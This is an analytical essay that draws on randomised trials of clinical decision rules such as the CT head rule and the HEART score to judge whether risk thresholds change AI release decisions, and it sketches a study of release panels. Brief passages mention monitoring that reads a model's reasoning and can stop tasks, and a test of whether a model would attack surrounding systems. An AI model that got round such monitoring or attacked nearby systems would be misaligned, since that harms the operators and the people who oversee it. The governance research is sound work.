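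The largest fall was at three community hospitals that had taken no part in earlier research on the neck rule. Doctors at some of the other hospitals may already have changed their habits, which would have reduced the programme's measured effect there. An impact study at an AI company could likewise understate a score's effect if the company's safety team had already used an informal version of it for years.

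The head rule was just as accurate, and doctors interpreted it about as well, but scans increased in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between the increases. One explanation for why scans didn't fall is that the hospitals were already scanning 62.8% of patients, almost exactly the rate that researchers had thought possible with the rule. That doesn't explain why scans rose by 13 percentage points. Scanners had become easier to access, and in crowded departments a scan could seem quicker than a careful examination. Many doctors also felt they could bypass the form without consequences.

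Some of the extra scans may have improved care. Before the programme, the six hospitals that introduced the head rule scanned between 36% and 75% of eligible patients, and those at the low end may have been scanning too few. The number of AI releases that a score delays would be as ambiguous a measure as the number of scans, because some delays would be mistakes.

For *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* (2013), Curran, Brehaut and colleagues interviewed eight doctors from four of the hospitals that had introduced the head rule. Seven thought the evidence for the rule was strong. But half found some criteria unclear, such as what counts as a dangerous accident, and five mentioned how easy it was to get a scan. The interviews covered only the head rule, so they cannot confirm that the neck rule met fewer obstacles.

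Another randomised trial gave doctors reminders of the head rule and feedback on their own scan orders. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules*, a review of such programmes, reports that the share of patients scanned fell from 41.5% to 39.8% with the programme and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it. The first trial's failure was therefore probably not specific to its hospitals.

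### The HEART score

The HEART score sorts emergency patients with chest pain by their risk of a serious heart problem. It gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors, and a blood test for heart damage. Patients with 3 points or fewer are meant to go home without more tests. The score's designers relied on clinical experience alone, and the designers of a score for AI release decisions would probably have to rely on experience alone too.

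Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, tested the score on 3,648 patients at nine Dutch hospitals. All nine began with usual care, and every six weeks one randomly chosen hospital started using the score, until all had switched. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, compares each hospital before and after its switch and uses the hospitals that have not yet switched to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

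| | Usual care | With the score | Simple difference | Difference after adjusting for hospital and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious heart event within six weeks | 22.2% | 18.9% | −3.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Sent home within four hours | 30.9% | 34.8% | +3.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Outpatient visits within three months | 59.8% | 69.6% | +9.8 points | −0.9 points |

The trial mainly tested whether using the score was safe. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase in heart events of up to 3 percentage points, and the data ruled out an increase above 2.1 points. They found no significant change in how many patients went home early or came back. Average costs were €197 lower per patient, but the true difference could have been from €876 lower to €450 higher.

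The most likely reason for the small effect is that doctors often did not act on low scores. They kept 291 of the 715 low-risk patients (41%) for longer observation or extra tests. They gave no reason for more than half of these overrides and cited "intuition" for another quarter. Their caution had some basis, because 2% of low-risk patients had a serious heart event, and one of them died. Staff had scored that patient 3, but the correct score was 4, which would have meant observation in hospital.

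Researchers can separate a score's weakness from people's reluctance to follow it by calculating what would have happened if everyone had followed it. Sanders and colleagues found this calculation in only two trials and in a later analysis of a third. The later analysis covered an American trial of a procedure based on the HEART score. Doctors in that trial ordered heart tests, against the procedure's advice, for 19 of 66 low-risk patients, none of whom had a serious heart event in the following month. If doctors had followed the advice, 53% of patients would have gone home early instead of 40%. In a Swiss trial of a score for feverish children, doctors who could override the score gave antibiotics to 42% of the children, the same share as doctors without the score. Following it strictly would have cut the share to 31%.

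### What the reviews found

The review by Sanders and colleagues covers 27 randomised trials of rules for 14 conditions. The results differ a good deal by condition:

- For sore throats, rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14% across five trials. In one of them, symptoms typically cleared up in four days instead of five.
- For suspected appendicitis, five trials together pointed to about a third fewer unnecessary operations, but the result was also compatible with no effect.
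- For pneumonia, three trials found fewer antibiotic prescriptions and no more bad outcomes. In two of these trials, doctors had to follow the score.
- For feverish children who might have a serious infection, three trials found no improvement in care.

Only three of the 27 trials had patients' health as their main outcome. In two of them, patients' symptoms improved. The other trial tested whether a score and two bedside tests could safely spare some people a scan for lung clots. About a third of patients avoided the scan, with no significant difference in later clots. Most of the remaining 24 trials mainly measured what doctors decided, which Sanders and colleagues consider not enough to judge whether a rule is useful. They also rated 20 of the 27 trials as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least three respects, and many researchers were testing rules they had developed themselves.

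Wallace, Uijen and colleagues (2016), in *Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care*, found 18 studies, 13 of them randomised, covering 14 rules. Ten studies reported an improvement in their main outcome. Rules for ankle, knee and neck injuries did best, changing doctors' use of scans in five of six studies, while scores for heart disease risk did worst, with no effect in three of four. One possible reason is that doctors use an injury rule to make an immediate decision about whether to order a scan, whereas a heart-risk score gives a probability and leaves several further steps to the doctor and the patient. If that is right, a release score should come with a specific action for each result.

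Outcomes are harder to measure for AI releases than in medicine. Trials of ankle rules can count missed fractures, but a study of release decisions could not count the catastrophes that a risk score prevented. It would have to measure whether the score changed decisions, and Sanders and colleagues find that kind of evidence insufficient in medicine.

### What thresholds have changed at AI developers

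The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that the model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and later that it did. In response, OpenAI delayed the model and then released it with restrictions. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and gave customers' versions the kind of monitoring it uses internally, which reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic credits earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy with stronger protection against jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. xAI, by contrast, removed draft limits that one of its models had already exceeded. The evidence about why each company acted comes from insiders or is inferred from the order of events.

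Companies have also held back when no threshold was involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three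 days, so a company can make a real and costly decision that barely changes the outcome.

| Restraint in 2026 | Had a model reached a threshold? | What else had happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | A reported jailbreak and a government order |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | No | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI delays and restricts Astra | Yes | The same break-in, a few weeks earlier |
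| Anthropic delays its next model | No | No incident, according to Amodei |

Four well-known cases show that restraint doesn't require a threshold, but not how often thresholds lead to restraint, because companies may not announce smaller changes. The argument for thresholds rests more on letting outsiders predict and check what a company will do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this argument in September, before Anthropic's delay, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

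### Why the order of events is weak evidence

OpenAI announced that Astra might reach a threshold, strengthened the safeguards, and later confirmed that the model had reached it. OpenAI might have done much the same without the threshold. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI had also strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High in that area, and several of its researchers had signed a petition for a slower pace.

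One of the safeguards, a test of whether Astra would attack surrounding systems, was based directly on the break-in, so the threshold can hardly be the reason for it. The threshold better explains the limits on advanced cybersecurity work, because they address what the model can do for an attacker. OpenAI had also committed in 2025, well before the break-in, to requiring safeguards during the development of any Critical model. The threshold therefore plausibly mattered, but nobody can say how much.

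The decision about safeguards could also have influenced the Critical finding, rather than the reverse. OpenAI's experts weigh all the evidence when they decide whether a model is Critical. If they already believed that Astra needed exceptional safeguards, they may have been more willing to call it Critical.

Medical trials show that a simple comparison over time can mislead. Scans rose by almost 7 percentage points even at hospitals that did nothing to introduce the head rule. In the Dutch trial, outpatient visits appeared to rise by nearly 10 points with the HEART score, but the increase disappeared after the researchers adjusted for hospital and time. During another programme for the head rule, scans fell from 83.4% to 73.4% of patients, but there was no comparison group, so it is unknown how much of the fall the programme caused.

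### A study that developers could run

Developers could get better evidence by recording what each member of a release panel would decide with and without the score. Medicine has a partial precedent. *Effect of clinical decision rules, patient cost and malpractice information* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians at two American health systems ordered brain scans for simulated patients online. The researchers tested whether seeing the head rule, a review of malpractice cases or the patient's likely costs influenced the orders. A study of release panels could use live decisions:

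1. Each member reads the test results without the score, then privately chooses to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it.
2. An outside body receives these choices before anyone on the panel sees the score. Staff who are not on the panel calculate the score with a formula fixed in advance.
3. Members see the score and choose again, giving a reason for any change.
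4. The panel meets, and the company reports its final decision to the outside body.
5. The outside body combines the records from all participating companies and publishes the totals on a fixed date.

Because outsiders hold the records, a company cannot rewrite a first choice or drop an embarrassing case. Pooling decisions across companies makes them faster to collect. A company with six major releases a year would need almost seven years to collect 40 decisions, while eight companies with five releases each could do it in one. The companies would all have to use the same score, or at least report results on the same scale, and agree in advance how to turn panel members' choices into one decision, for instance by majority vote.

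If the score changes 4 of the 40 decisions, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 24%. If it changes none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. With 40 changes in 400 decisions, the range would narrow to about 7% to 13%, but the same eight companies would take ten years to make that many decisions.

Counting individual members' choices would help less than it seems to, because members who read the same file tend to react alike. Five members for each of 40 models would give 200 pairs of choices, but if the members' reactions had a correlation of 0.5, these would carry about as much information as 67 independent pairs.

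The study should also record how often the score differed from the panel's first view. A score that differed on only one model mostly matched what the panel already thought, and a developer might drop it if it adds nothing. If the score differed on ten models and the panel never changed its view, the panel ignored it, and the developer may need to make the score's recommendations clearer or limit overrides more strictly.

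People sometimes change their minds simply because someone asks them twice. To allow for this, the organisers could randomly choose half the members to reread the file at step 3 without the score, and show them the score only after they had chosen again. If 12% of the members who saw the score changed their choice and 4% of the others did, the score would account for about 8 of the 12 percentage points. The Astra case lacks this random comparison.

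Even so, the study could not show that the changes were improvements. With only four changed decisions, it could barely show which direction they tended to go. If three moved towards caution and one towards release, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time.

Taking part could also change how the panel behaves. Members who have recorded a first choice may be reluctant to change it, which would make the score look less influential than it is. Others may change their choice too readily because they want to appear open to evidence.

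The study's largest gap is that a score may have most of its effect before the panel meets. Engineers who expect a high score may add safeguards months earlier, or tune the tests until the score looks acceptable. The score could then match every member's first choice, and the study would find no effect.

A stepped-wedge trial could detect these earlier effects. A regulator that planned to require a score could introduce it at 12 companies in random order, adding three every six months. Over two and a half years, at five releases per company per year, the trial would cover about 150 decisions, half of them made under the requirement. If companies restricted or delayed 20% of models without the score and 40% with it, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of at least 14 percentage points. The trial could therefore detect a large effect on decisions but would probably miss a small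 one.
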